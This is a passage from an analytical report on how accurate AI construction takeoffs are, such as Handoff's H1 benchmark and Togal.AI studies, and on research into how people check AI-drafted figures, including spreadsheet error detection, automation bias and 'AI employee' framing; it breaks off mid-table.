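For H1, the score is 0.861<sup>0.4</sup> × 0.788<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 0.942 × 0.867 ≈ 0.816, or 81.6 percent. Multiplying the two terms stops a system from scoring well by listing one easy item correctly and ignoring the rest of the house. Handoff gave precision more weight because the reference may be missing an item, whereas a wrong quantity is clearly a mistake.

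| | Coverage | Precision | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff-H1 | 86.1% | 78.8% | 81.6% |
| Independent estimators | 65.5% | 87.9% | 77.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best general model | 77.3% | 52.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest | 26.7% | 44.7% | 34.7% |

Applying the formula to the estimators' averages gives 78.1 rather than 77.6, probably because Handoff scored each house separately and then averaged the scores. That method gives a lower result when performance varies a lot between houses.

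H1's lead over the estimators depends on how the two measures are weighted. If precision had three-quarters of the weight, the estimators would score higher, at about 81.7 to 80.6. H1 would stay ahead of Claude Fable 5 under any weighting because it scores higher on both measures.

Multiplying coverage by precision gives a rough picture of what happens to each 100 items in the reference:

| | Found, quantity within 25% | Found, quantity wrong | Missing or wrongly specified |
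|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff-H1 | 67.8 | 18.3 | 13.9 |
| Independent estimators | 57.6 | 7.9 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 40.8 | 36.5 | 22.7 |

About four-fifths of the estimators' errors were missing or wrongly specified items. About three-fifths of Claude Fable 5's errors were wrong quantities. H1's errors were more evenly divided, and the weakest general models' errors were mostly missing items.

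H1 had the higher combined score on six of the ten houses. This is weak evidence that it is better than an estimator, because if the two were equally good, H1 would still win on six or more houses about 38 percent of the time by chance. The difference in consistency is more striking, with H1's scores staying within nine points of each other and the estimators' ranging over more than 30. The estimators produced both the best and the worst takeoffs, so a firm with an excellent estimator may gain little from H1's accuracy.

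### Drywall, siding and plumbing

The gap between people and software varied widely by trade. These are the combined scores:

| Trade | Handoff-H1 | Estimators | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 72 | 72 | 54 |
| Framing | 82 | 71 | 54 |
| Roofing | 79 | 69 | 64 |
| Siding | 65 | 82 | 51 |
| Insulation | 76 | 62 | 68 |
| Drywall | 85 | 61 | 52 |
| Electrical | 81 | 85 | 70 |
| Plumbing | 94 | 89 | 90 |
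| Windows and doors | 88 | 89 | 69 |

Plumbing was easy for nearly everyone because it consists largely of fixtures that a person or program can count. Drywall is harder because an estimator has to work out wall and ceiling areas and then find the right board for each room, which may be specified only in a small detail drawing. The estimators often skipped such items. They also missed joists, rafters, beams and steel reinforcement.

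The estimators outperformed the AI most clearly on siding. Handoff attributes its system's low score to the drawings, which show siding materials inconsistently, so the vision software has no reliable pattern to recognize.

These scores combine both measures, so a low siding score doesn't show whether the takeoff missed the siding or measured it wrongly. A reviewer can still use the scores to decide where to start. With an H1 takeoff, siding and concrete deserve more time than plumbing.

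### What a reviewer has to check

Suppose H1 drafts a takeoff with average accuracy for a house with 100 reference items. About 86 of its lines match reference items, but 18 of those have quantities off by more than a quarter. The other 14 items are missing or have the wrong specification. A reviewer who remeasures every line in the draft can correct the 18 wrong quantities but won't find missing items, while a reviewer who only looks for gaps won't correct the quantities.

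The reviewer therefore has to do both jobs, and a draft from a general model needs even more measuring. Claude Fable 5 would match about 77 items but get the quantities wrong for 36 or 37 of them. At that error rate, the draft is useful mainly as a checklist of materials, and the estimator should measure everything again.

The reviewer also has to look for line items that aren't in the plans. Neither coverage nor precision counts them, so a takeoff could include a nonexistent second staircase without lowering its score. Handoff noticed a related problem when it tried Bluebeam Max, an assistant built on Claude that answers questions and takes measurements as an estimator works through the drawings. Bluebeam Max read text and schedules reliably but double-counted doors that appeared on more than one sheet.

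Estimators are well suited to correcting quantities, since they measured more precisely than any of the AI systems, but they may be less good at noticing missing items. An estimator who leaves the rafters out of their own takeoff could easily overlook their absence from a draft. It might work better for the estimator to prepare a takeoff first and then compare it with the software's. If the two missed items independently, both would miss only about 5 of every 100 items (0.345 × 0.139 ≈ 0.048). The true figure is probably higher, because both can easily miss a note in a small detail drawing.

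Handoff did not test either arrangement. It scored estimators and software separately, so its results don't show how many of H1's errors an estimator would correct or how many good quantities an estimator would make worse.

### Studies of people working with AI takeoffs

No published study appears to have had professional estimators correct AI takeoffs of whole buildings and then scored the corrected takeoffs against independently agreed answers. Four smaller studies cover parts of this, three of them using Togal.AI, a commercial program that measures floor plans.

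*Togal.AI vs On-Screen Takeoff*, by Marulanda, Lines and colleagues, reports March 2025 tests in which a first-time user measured floor plans of a fire station and a hotel. The user ran the AI, measured the same items by hand in a standard program, and then corrected every AI quantity that differed from the manual one by 5 percent or more. Running the AI and correcting its quantities took about 71 percent less time than measuring by hand, and nearly all the corrected quantities were within 5 percent of the manual ones.

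The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the user already had a finished manual takeoff to show which AI quantities were wrong. A contractor who uses AI to avoid measuring by hand would have to spend time finding the errors. The AI also left out significant areas, such as roof and upper-floor projections, which a reviewer without a second takeoff might miss.

The user noticed they were inclined to trust the AI, and several times changed the manual takeoff to match it. Some of those changes probably improved the takeoff, because the software traced certain areas more neatly, but nobody can tell which ones without a third measurement.

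In *Testing AI Accuracy in Quantity Takeoff*, Sadeh, Geloso and Todorov compared Togal.AI's takeoff of a two-story university building in Utica, New York, with a contractor's. Eleven of the 13 counts matched exactly. Twelve of Togal.AI's 15 areas were lower than the contractor's, but none of the 15 differed by more than 14 percent. Twenty-seven of the 29 quantities would meet Handoff's 25 percent standard.

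That is better than H1's precision, but the task was easier. The contractor's list already specified which items to measure, so the software could not lose points for leaving one out. People also reviewed and corrected its markings before exporting the quantities, and the study doesn't separate their contribution from the software's.

On average, the software's ceiling areas differed from the contractor's by 7.0 percent, its exterior areas by 4.1 percent and its floor areas by 3.7 percent, which makes ceilings the least accurate of the three. Sadeh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the software was most accurate on ceilings and least accurate on exterior finishes. Their statistical test ranked the differences from most negative to most positive, so it identified the ceilings as the most underestimated, not the most accurate.

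One of the two failures may not have been the software's fault. The contractor listed 12,978 feet of baseboard and Togal.AI measured 2,699, which the study counted as a 79 percent error by the AI. But the contractor's figure looks like a typing error. The building has 16,000 square feet of floor, and if that were divided into forty rooms, each 20 feet by 20, their walls would total only 3,200 feet. A reviewer who finds a large disagreement should check both numbers before correcting either.

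In *Integrating AI in Construction Estimation Education* (Zhao, Lin and Na, 2025), 60 students measured the flooring of a school building. With Togal.AI they worked 51.3 percent faster than with Bluebeam Revu, a program for measuring on screen, and their accuracy improved by 20.4 percent. Flooring has clear boundaries, so the task was favorable for the software. The students also had much less experience than a professional reviewer.

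Professionals may save less time than that. For *AI integration in construction cost estimation*, Chau, Wang and Seni (2026) interviewed 12 estimators from eight US cost consultancies and general contractors. They describe a "verification paradox", in which estimators repeat the takeoff by hand to check the AI and so lose the time it saved. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is, but Handoff's results suggest that repeating the takeoff is reasonable. If one in five matched quantities is badly wrong and nothing marks the wrong ones, an estimator who is responsible for the price has good reason to remeasure them all.

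Interviewees also considered signals of uncertainty a priority. If software could accurately mark doubtful quantities, an estimator could remeasure those and leave most of the others alone. Before relying on this, a firm would need to test on finished jobs whether the marked quantities were the wrong ones.

### How far to trust the Handoff results

Handoff chose the drawings, wrote the scoring rules, employed the experts who audited the answers and sells the system that won. Handoff AI's *HANDOFF LAUNCHES H1* (2026), a press release from July, also makes larger claims than the paper. It reports the same score of 81.6 percent for H1, but 15 drawing sets instead of ten, eight rival models instead of seven, and a lead of more than 30 points instead of about 20. The release may describe an earlier version of the test, but the paper is the better source because it explains how Handoff got its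 numbers.

In the company's favor, the scoring software is public, and researchers can request the drawings and reference answers. Outsiders can therefore repeat the test.

The reference answers could favor either the estimators or H1. They began as estimators' takeoffs, which helps people who measure the same way. But Handoff's staff corrected them, and the company curates the building conventions that H1 uses. If the corrections follow those conventions, H1 has an advantage. For example, an estimator who lists ordinary drywall in a bathroom scores a miss if the reference calls for moisture-resistant board.

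The AI judge adds another uncertainty. Averaging ten runs reduces random variation, but it doesn't help if GPT-5.5 consistently accepts matches that a person would reject.

The 25 percent tolerance is a more serious problem for anyone deciding whether to sign a quote. The wall area in the extension quote would count as correct, even though it was 20 percent too high because the software did not deduct the door and windows. The roofer's area for the sloping roof, which was 17 percent too low, would also count as correct. Handoff points out that when an estimator remeasures the same job, the result often differs by up to 10 percent. That is a good reason not to set the limit at 10 percent, but a 15 percent limit would also have allowed for this variation.

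The tolerance treats small counts more harshly. Listing two windows instead of three is a 33 percent error and fails, while listing 19 doors instead of 20 passes. The scores also aren't weighted by cost, so a missing steel beam counts the same as a missing box of electrical outlets, although the contractor would lose far more on the beam.

All ten projects were houses or similar residential jobs, so the results may not apply to offices, hospitals or multistory buildings. Anthropic and OpenAI have also replaced Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 with newer versions since the test, so H1's lead over general models may now be smaller.

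The instructions given to general models can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Buildrix* (2026), a test of AI agents on eight building-engineering tasks, a clear, structured request raised the average score from 27 to 75, close to the engineers' level. *Buildrix* did not test takeoffs, but a firm that gets poor quantities from a general model could try rewriting its request before blaming the software.

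### Tests of whether AI can read drawings

*CEQuest* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2025), an earlier test, gave five models 164 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about construction drawings and estimating. The best model, GPT-4.1, answered 75 percent correctly, and the others scored between 62 and 65 percent. These models are now well out of date, and choosing an answer from a list is much easier than producing a takeoff.

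In that test, three of the five models, including GPT-4.1, rounded a concrete order down, a mistake still worth checking for. The slab's volume was 5.33 cubic yards, and the models chose 5 because it was the nearest whole number. An estimator rounds up, since a crew that runs out of concrete can't finish the slab. A reviewer who only repeated the volume calculation would miss the mistake.

General models have been less accurate at counting symbols on a drawing than at reading its text. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 120 floor plans. The share of plans on which a model counted the doors or windows exactly right was often only 40 to 55 percent, while the best accuracy on questions about text was 95 percent. The test dates from January 2026, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among those tested.

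Togal.AI's counts in Utica were much better, but that program specializes in floor plans and its users had corrected the markings. Counts also depend on the rules used: Kondratenko and colleagues told the models to count a double door as two doors and a sliding glass door as a window. A contractor who orders from such a count could buy the wrong products even if the model followed the rules, so a reviewer should find out what the software counts as a door.

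Sometimes the drawings don't contain the information a takeoff needs. Ngo's *VLMs cannot automate construction takeoff. The data is not in the drawings* describes an attempt to automate takeoffs for a maker of steel frames, using Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. On four townhouse projects, the software's accuracy ranged from about 40 to 73 percent, measured against the human takeoffs. On a fifth project, it produced nothing that Ngo could score.

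Each of the manufacturer's customers had its own way of naming items, dividing them, and deciding which parts of a building the price should cover. In a separate test on two projects, Ngo gave the software the estimator's working notes with the final measurements removed. Accuracy reached at most 77.5 percent, or 68 percent if the labels also had to be right. This is a small test of one specialized product, but a takeoff can cover the wrong parts of a building on any job where the scope is unclear. A reviewer can't find that error by comparing the takeoff only with the drawings, and has to ask the customer what the price should include.

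## Checking figures and categories that an AI has filled in

In Handoff's test, estimators and software each prepared a takeoff from scratch. A reviewer instead has to decide which of the figures already on the page are wrong. Researchers were studying that task long before AI produced any of the figures, mostly by planting errors in spreadsheets and counting how many the reviewers found.

### Planted errors in spreadsheets

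*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) describes the best-known experiment, in which 60 information systems students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, the students found 63 percent of the errors, even though Panko had taken steps to stop them from rushing. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three and found 83 percent. Panko later tallied eight laboratory experiments, with 982 participants in all, and again found a detection rate of 63 percent.

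The groups found no new errors when they met. Members only pooled what they had already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found. A firm could probably get the same benefit by having three people check a budget separately and then merging their lists.

The groups also found fewer errors than three people would if each missed errors at random. Individual students missed an average of 37 percent of the errors, so all three would miss the same error only about 5 percent of the time (0.37³), and a group would find 95 percent. The groups actually found 83 percent, which suggests that some errors were hard for everyone. For example, if 96 percent of students found each of four easy errors and 30 percent found each of four hard ones, individuals would average 63 percent and groups 83 percent. Working in threes would then raise detection of the hard errors from 30 to 66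 percent and barely affect the easy ones. This fits Panko's finding that groups helped most with the errors that individuals found difficult.

*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) reviews a 1993 experiment by Dennis Galletta and colleagues in which people found 56 percent of the errors on average. Certified public accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones. The students in the 1999 experiment were overconfident when they worked alone, so a reviewer's feeling of having been thorough is poor evidence that the review was thorough.

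Many people look over a colleague's spreadsheet to see whether it seems reasonable, but Panko says in the same review that he knows of no evidence that this substantially reduces errors or catches the most serious ones. Comparing a total with the cost of a finished building, as the surveyor could have done for the Heathrow hotel, is a better check because it uses an outside figure.

Another shortcut is to inspect only the complicated parts. Suppose a budget has 10 complex formulas, of which 10 percent are wrong, and 190 simple ones, of which 3 percent are wrong. The complex formulas contain one error and the simple ones about six, so a reviewer who checks only the complex ones misses most of the errors.

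People reviewing an AI draft can accept its mistakes, a problem that also occurs with automatic checkers. When Galletta and colleagues had students write with or without a grammar checker, those who used it made more grammatical errors because they often accepted its wrong suggestions.

### Emissions figures "according to the AI"

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment on how people check figures that they believe an AI has extracted. Each of 2,784 online workers in the United States saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," which the worker had to mark as correct or incorrect. The Scope 1 category covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other emissions along its supply chain.

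The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without using an AI, and imitated errors that language models had made on similar tables, so they knew which values were wrong and why. They used the first three tables to shape the workers' first impression of the supposed AI and scored the workers only on the other seven. Four of those seven had a wrong value and three had a correct one.

The workers judged about two-thirds of the seven values correctly. This is a weak result, since someone who marked every value as wrong without looking would have got four of the seven right, or 57 percent.

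How often they caught an error depended heavily on its type. The last column below gives a rough equivalent of each type in the house extension quote.

| Error in the emissions figure | How often workers caught it | Similar error in a quote or cost plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped value, such as two confused digits | 82% | 570 square feet of drywall entered as 750 |
| Real value from the wrong year or scope | About 77% | The patio door's price entered for a window |
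| Value that breaks one of the rules for what counts | 31% | Heating-pipe insulation coded as 07, with the wall insulation |

Workers could find the first two kinds by comparing the statement with the table. To find the third, they had to apply a rule, for instance that a figure must cover the whole company or be an absolute amount, not a percentage. The rules were printed at the bottom of every screen, but most workers still accepted values that broke them.

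A wrong cost code can be just as easy to accept. MasterFormat puts insulation for heating pipes in division 23, with other heating work, and insulation for walls in division 07. If software files both under 07, a reviewer will catch the error only if they know this rule and think of it, because the description, quantity and price are all correct and insulation seems to belong under that heading.

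This comparison with cost plans is an analogy, because the workers were not professionals, earned £1.95 for the task and were not checking building costs. An estimator who uses cost codes every day would probably catch more than 31 percent of the wrong ones. Some coding errors, such as concrete footings listed under finishes, are obvious to anyone.

Only two of the ten tables had severely low accuracy, and the AI's value was correct on one of them, from the phone company BlackBerry. The 31 percent figure for rule-based errors therefore probably comes mostly from the other table, and a different rule could have given a quite different result.

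To see that the value in the BlackBerry table was correct, workers had to know that companies can count emissions from electricity in two ways. 79 percent of them wrongly rejected the value. A reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge can reject good lines as well as accept bad ones, and a surveyor who "corrects" good lines makes the cost plan worse.

### Why one detection rate can mislead

When a manager tests reviewers by planting errors, their scores depend on the mix of error types. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in a cost plan: eight mistyped quantities, eight prices from the wrong row and four wrong codes. At the rates in the experiment, a reviewer finds about 14 of them, or 70 percent. If a second manager plants two mistyped quantities, two wrong prices and 16 wrong codes, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, finds about eight, or 41 percent.

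Mistyped numbers are the easiest errors to plant, so a firm that designs its own test will tend to overestimate how well its checkers do. It would learn more by planting different types of error in the same proportions as its software makes them and recording the detection rate for each type. For errors that a checker spots 31 percent of the time, a dip sample has to be roughly three times as large.

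### When a correction takes extra work

Half of the workers only had to click a button to mark a value as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right value. Beck and colleagues expected the extra work to discourage corrections, and the workers who had to type did mark fewer values as wrong and accept more of the AI's errors.

They also raised fewer false alarms, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The workers who had to type were slightly more accurate, at 68 percent against 66, but the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, sex and time spent. The safest reading is that typing made no difference to accuracy.

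The abstract gives a worse impression because it reports the missed errors but leaves out the false alarms and the unchanged accuracy. Beck and colleagues published a version with a milder abstract in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. The earlier abstract described a "dangerous overreliance" on AI among its admirers, while the new one says they tended to accept incorrect suggestions more often. On typing, the new abstract still mentions only the missed errors.

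Unchanged accuracy can still leave a contractor worse off, because accuracy counts missed errors and false alarms equally. Suppose a quote has 100 lines, ten of them wrong. A reviewer who only has to click finds seven of the errors and wrongly flags 18 good lines, while one who has to type finds six and wrongly flags 17. Both are right about 79 lines. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to clear and a missed error costs £2,000, requiring the reviewer to type saves ten minutes but loses the firm £2,000.

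The researchers suggest having one group judge the values and another correct them, so that no one creates work for themselves by finding an error. In a two-person firm, the estimator could mark doubtful lines and the bookkeeper could look up the right figures, at least for prices and codes. Someone who works alone can mark all the doubtful lines before fixing any, but will still know that each mark adds to their own work.

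### Bonuses, first impressions and attitudes to AI

Offering half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10 percent made no meaningful difference. For an average worker the bonus was worth about 7.5 pence (0.1 × £0.75), or 4 percent of the fee, so the result is little evidence of whether a substantial reward would make an estimator more careful. The workers may also have been trying as hard as they could already, and been limited by not knowing the emissions rules, which a bonus would not have changed.

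First impressions had no clear effect either. Workers whose first three values were all wrong were no better at judging the next seven than workers whose first three were all right. This may be because only workers who noticed the early errors had reason to become warier.

Workers' attitudes toward AI mattered more. A week before the task, the researchers surveyed some of the workers about their feelings toward AI and automation, and 1,230 of them later checked the tables. The more skeptical half were more accurate. They raised more false alarms than the AI enthusiasts but accepted fewer of the AI's errors, and this held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like the enthusiasts.

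The researchers could assign the typing rule at random but not people's attitudes, and people who are wary of AI may differ in other ways, such as how they read tables. The results therefore don't justify hiring skeptics or telling staff to distrust AI. A firm that wants to know who reviews well can plant errors and see who catches them, which is more reliable than a questionnaire.

The experiment also can't show how many errors people missed because they thought an AI had supplied the values, since every worker saw an AI suggestion and there was no comparison group. Panko's students missed more than a third of the errors in a spreadsheet when no AI was involved, so some of the misses here would surely have happened anyway. The next section covers the evidence on over-trust, including an experiment in which people reviewed budgets.

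### Lawyers checking invoices line by line

Trained reviewers can also struggle when they have to check each line against a written rule. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared lawyers, other experienced invoice reviewers and six AI models on 50 legal invoices with 492 line items. The reviewers and models had to find charges that broke a client's billing guidelines, which included caps on certain expenses and bans on charging for clerical work or lumping unrelated tasks into one entry. A contractor does something similar when checking a subcontractor's invoice against the agreed rates.

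The AI models did better than every group of people:

| Reviewer | Score on individual lines |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the best model | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the weakest model | 0.52 |
| Experienced lawyers | 0.43 |
| Early-career lawyers | 0.40 |
| Experienced non-lawyers | 0.37 |

These are F-scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of a reviewer's flags that were justified:

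F = 2 × detection rate × share justified ÷ (detection rate + share justified)

The score falls if either part is low, but it doesn't show which one. A lawyer who finds 30 percent of the bad lines and is right in 75 percent of their objections scores 0.43. So does one who finds 75 percent of the bad lines but is right in only 30 percent of their objections. The first lets overcharges through and the second starts needless arguments, so a client would want to handle them differently.

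On the simpler question of whether to approve or dispute a whole invoice, the best models matched the reference answer on 46 of 50 invoices (92 percent), and experienced lawyers matched it 72 percent of the time.

All five authors work for Onit, which conducted the research and sells software for managing legal spending. They write that AI has already arrived in this market, so readers have reason to look closely at how they set up the comparison.

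The reference answers came from nine experienced reviewers, each of whom read every invoice. They were fairly consistent about which lines to dispute but often disagreed about which rule a line broke. Their agreement on the rule was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the lawyers' "errors" may therefore be defensible readings of the guidelines. Onit's researchers acknowledge that this subjectivity could explain some of the inconsistency in both the human and the AI results.

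The conditions also favored the software. Onit's staff repeatedly tested and refined the instructions for each model, whereas the human reviewers had one pass and could not revise their answers. The reviewers also knew nothing about the legal matters behind the invoices, though they normally would have. Experienced lawyers spent an average of 195 seconds on an invoice, or about 20 seconds per line, which is little time to compare an entry with a page of rules.

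Even so, the gap between the models and the people is too wide to dismiss. The weakest of the six models beat the best group of people on individual lines, and newer models have since replaced all six. Where a firm can write down its rules, as it can for cost codes, software may do the first check better than a tired professional.

The study gives some reason to doubt that professional training alone would raise the 31 percent for rule-based errors to an acceptable level. It doesn't show how well lawyers would review the software's work, because people and models checked the invoices separately.

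### Accountants who work with AI classifications

The nearest thing to field evidence on cost codes comes from bookkeeping, where someone has to assign every payment to an account. If a contractor pays $400 to a builders' supplier, the software might suggest "materials" or "small tools" with a confidence score, and the accountant accepts or changes the suggestion.

For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) worked with a company that makes AI accounting software, surveying 277 accountants and analyzing hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients per week and finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. The researchers note in the study's registration that the firms had chosen to use AI, so part of the difference may come from the kind of firm that adopts it early.

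Experienced accountants were more selective about when to rely on the software. They used it more than junior staff did for simple work such as categorizing transactions, and less for difficult work such as accruals (costs incurred but not yet paid). They were also more likely to step in when the software's confidence score was low. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that junior staff more often accepted a suggestion even when the software had marked it as uncertain. CFO Dive, a trade publication, quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced staff may also underuse good suggestions.

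Seniority doesn't remove the problem. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* quotes researchers as writing that accountants "tend to still follow AI's suggestions" when the software proposes differing categories for an uncertain transaction. A second opinion would be most valuable on these transactions.

The comparison between senior and junior staff may also rest on few people. According to the economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), only nine of the surveyed accountants worked at the partner firm, whose records provided the task-level detail.

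It is harder to tell whether the accounts became more accurate. The researchers found that AI users sorted transactions into 12 percent more accounts, and they treat this as a sign of better reporting. But the extra detail is useful only if the entries are in the right accounts. For example, if a contractor's software splits "materials" into timber, plasterboard and fixings, then files the screws under plasterboard, two of the three subtotals are wrong.

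A small pilot experiment gives better evidence on accuracy because the researchers randomly assigned accountants to work with or without AI help. Those with AI categorized transactions faster and more accurately. The registered plan was to recruit about 300 accountants for the full experiment and survey, with 50 using AI and 50 in the comparison group.

Overall results can improve even when review is poor. Suppose an accountant working alone codes 85 of 100 transactions correctly, and the software codes 92 correctly. If the accountant accepts every suggestion, accuracy rises by seven percentage points, even though the accountant has caught none of the software's eight errors. The contractor benefits from the software but has no reason to count the accountant's approval as a check.

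### Whether low confidence marks the wrong lines

Intervening when an AI's confidence is low makes sense only if its wrong answers get the low scores, which isn't always the case. *SenseAI* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,439 AI classifications of financial sentiment, mostly by GPT-5.2, each with a confidence score and a human review. Reviewers corrected items scored at 70 percent about as often as those scored at 60 percent, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between an item's confidence score and whether it was corrected.

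That result is limited because 71 percent of the scores were between 60 and 69, which left little variation to learn from, and a program that sorts building costs may calculate its scores differently. It is still a reason to test the scores before relying on them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, draws on research that distinguishes the ability to produce a confidence score from the ability to predict failures with it.

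A contractor can run the test on a finished job. Say the software assigned cost codes to 500 lines, marked 100 of them as uncertain and got 40 of the 500 wrong. If 30 of the errors are among the marked lines, the bookkeeper can find three-quarters of the errors by checking a fifth of the lines. If only eight are, the marks are no better than a random selection, and a bookkeeper who checks only the marked lines will leave 32 errors in the accounts.

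## Whether reviewers trust AI drafts too much

A bookkeeper who approves a wrong cost code hasn't necessarily trusted the software too much. People miss errors in every kind of document, as Panko's students did in a spreadsheet that involved no AI. To show over-trust, researchers need to find either that people miss more errors when they believe a document came from AI, or that they do worse with AI advice than without it.

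### Two tests for over-trust

Suppose a firm gives 100 estimators the house extension quote with four planted errors. It tells half of them that a colleague wrote the quote and the other half that software did. If the estimators find 60 percent of the errors in the colleague's quote and 45 percent in the software's, the 15-point difference is over-trust in the software, because only the label changed. If they find 45 percent under both labels, they check poorly, but not because they think software wrote the quote.

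The firm could instead ask two groups for the wall area, giving the first only the drawings and the second the drawings plus the software's wrong answer, 396 square feet. If 90 percent of the first group reach the correct 330 but only 60 percent of the second do, the suggestion has made people less accurate. This comparison can't show that people accepted the figure *because* it came from software, since a colleague's note saying 396 might have misled just as many.

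The harm from bad suggestions also has to be weighed against the help from good ones. If 97 percent of estimators get the area right when the software does, and the software is right a share *p* of the time, they do better with it than without it when:

97*p* + 60(1 − *p*) > 90, so *p* > 30/37, or about 81 percent

Software can therefore mislead people regularly and still improve their work.

Checking less than before is also not proof of over-trust. By the same reasoning as the negligence formula, if checking a line costs £2 and a missed error costs £50, a check is worth making when 10 percent of the lines are wrong but not when 2 percent are. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who check less for rational reasons like this, without any bias. The client may still have grounds to complain, because the estimator's calculation leaves out any losses that fall on the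 client.

### Budgets from a tool, an "AI employee" and a person

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a contractor's budget review. In it, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents, all of which contained planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions.

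Everyone in a given field saw the same documents, but the researchers varied the stated author. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that reported to them and appeared on the department's organization chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee who also reported to them.

The main measure, as in Onit's study of legal invoices, was an F-score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were justified. With the AI tool label, managers caught 41 percent of the errors, and 70 percent of their flags were justified. Their average F-score was 0.48, slightly lower than the score calculated from those two averages, because the researchers scored each manager separately.

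The label made no significant difference on average. Managers caught about 41 percent of the errors whether they believed the author was a tool, an AI employee or a person. Allowing for chance, the true difference in the share of errors caught between the tool and person labels is unlikely to be more than about four percentage points in either direction. This direct test of over-trust found none in the group as a whole, although managers missed more than half the errors under every label.

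The experiment may understate how much an author label influences managers in a real office. About a quarter of the managers in the AI tool group couldn't correctly name the author afterwards, and the label can't have influenced those who didn't notice it. The published averages combine budgets with job descriptions, so they don't show whether finance managers reacted differently. Only 11 percent of the managers in the initial survey worked in manufacturing or construction.

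### Companies with AI on the organization chart

Before the experiment, Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers. Of these, 23 percent reported that their organization already listed AI agents, meaning software that can carry out tasks on its own, on an organization or workflow chart. In those companies the "AI employee" label did seem to matter:

| | All managers | Companies without AI on the chart | Companies with AI on the chart |
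|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the AI tool label | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Change with the "AI employee" label | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
| Change with the human employee label | +0.001 | −0.014 | +0.052 |

These detailed figures come from a March 2026 draft, but the main result has changed very little in later versions. The drop from 0.44 is about 16 percent, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives the same percentage for the version published in July. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a November blog post about a newer version, gives 17 percent.

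Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where Wiles's co-authors work, has publicized a broader claim. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* reports that more than 1,200 managers were studied and that they identified 18 percent fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. That figure is about right for the companies with AI on the chart, where the share of errors caught fell from 37 percent to about 30, a relative drop of 19 percent. But BCG's summary omits that condition, so a reader would take the figure to apply to managers in general. Among all the managers in the experiment, the score fell by less than 1 percent. The 1,200 figure also refers to the people surveyed, about a third of whom did not take part in the experiment or failed its attention check.

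Even with the condition attached, the result is fragile. If 23 percent of the managers with a usable score came from companies with AI on the chart, the result is based on about 55 people per label. The estimated difference between the two kinds of company is 0.084, but allowing for chance, it could be as small as about 0.01 or as large as about 0.16.

Heil notes that this was not the main comparison the researchers had registered in advance. They also split the managers by daily AI use, company size and whether they worked in technology, and found no similar pattern. That counts against the idea that the chart merely identifies large or enthusiastic companies. But the more ways researchers divide a sample, the more likely one division is to produce a result by luck. With four independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is about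 19 percent (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>).

The wording of the labels could also account for part of the gap. The managers read that they had only recently started using the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, and it would be reasonable to check a new tool more carefully than a colleague with a track record. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had also been there for six months and managers didn't check his work less carefully than the tool's.

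### Trusting the draft or passing on the job

Wiles doesn't think the managers in these companies believed the AI employee's work was better. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she told HCAMag. The managers' other answers support this. With the "AI tool" label, managers assigned 51 percent of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 19 percent to the AI. With the "AI employee" label, they assigned about 42 percent to themselves and 27 percent to the AI. Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that one manager told the researchers about an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong at that company, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

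The managers could also ask another person to review the documents again. Almost all of them did when they had nothing to lose, so the researchers added a stake. A manager who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors themselves, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Under these rules, in companies with AI on the chart, half of the managers with the "AI tool" label asked for another review, compared with 72 percent of those with the "AI employee" label.

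Asking for a second reviewer is not automation bias in the usual sense, because someone who trusted the draft too much would see little need for one. Most managers had caught fewer than half of the errors and were right to ask, though much of the press coverage treats the requests as buck-passing. The March draft includes a measure of whether each manager made the right choice under the ticket rules. In companies with AI on the chart, the "AI employee" label *raised* the share who did by about 17 percentage points.

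Nobody carried out the second reviews, so the experiment can't show whether they would have made up for the weaker first ones. A rough calculation suggests they might have. Assume that a second reviewer finds 37 percent of whatever errors remain:

| Label | Caught by the first reviewer | Caught after a second review | Share who ask for one | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
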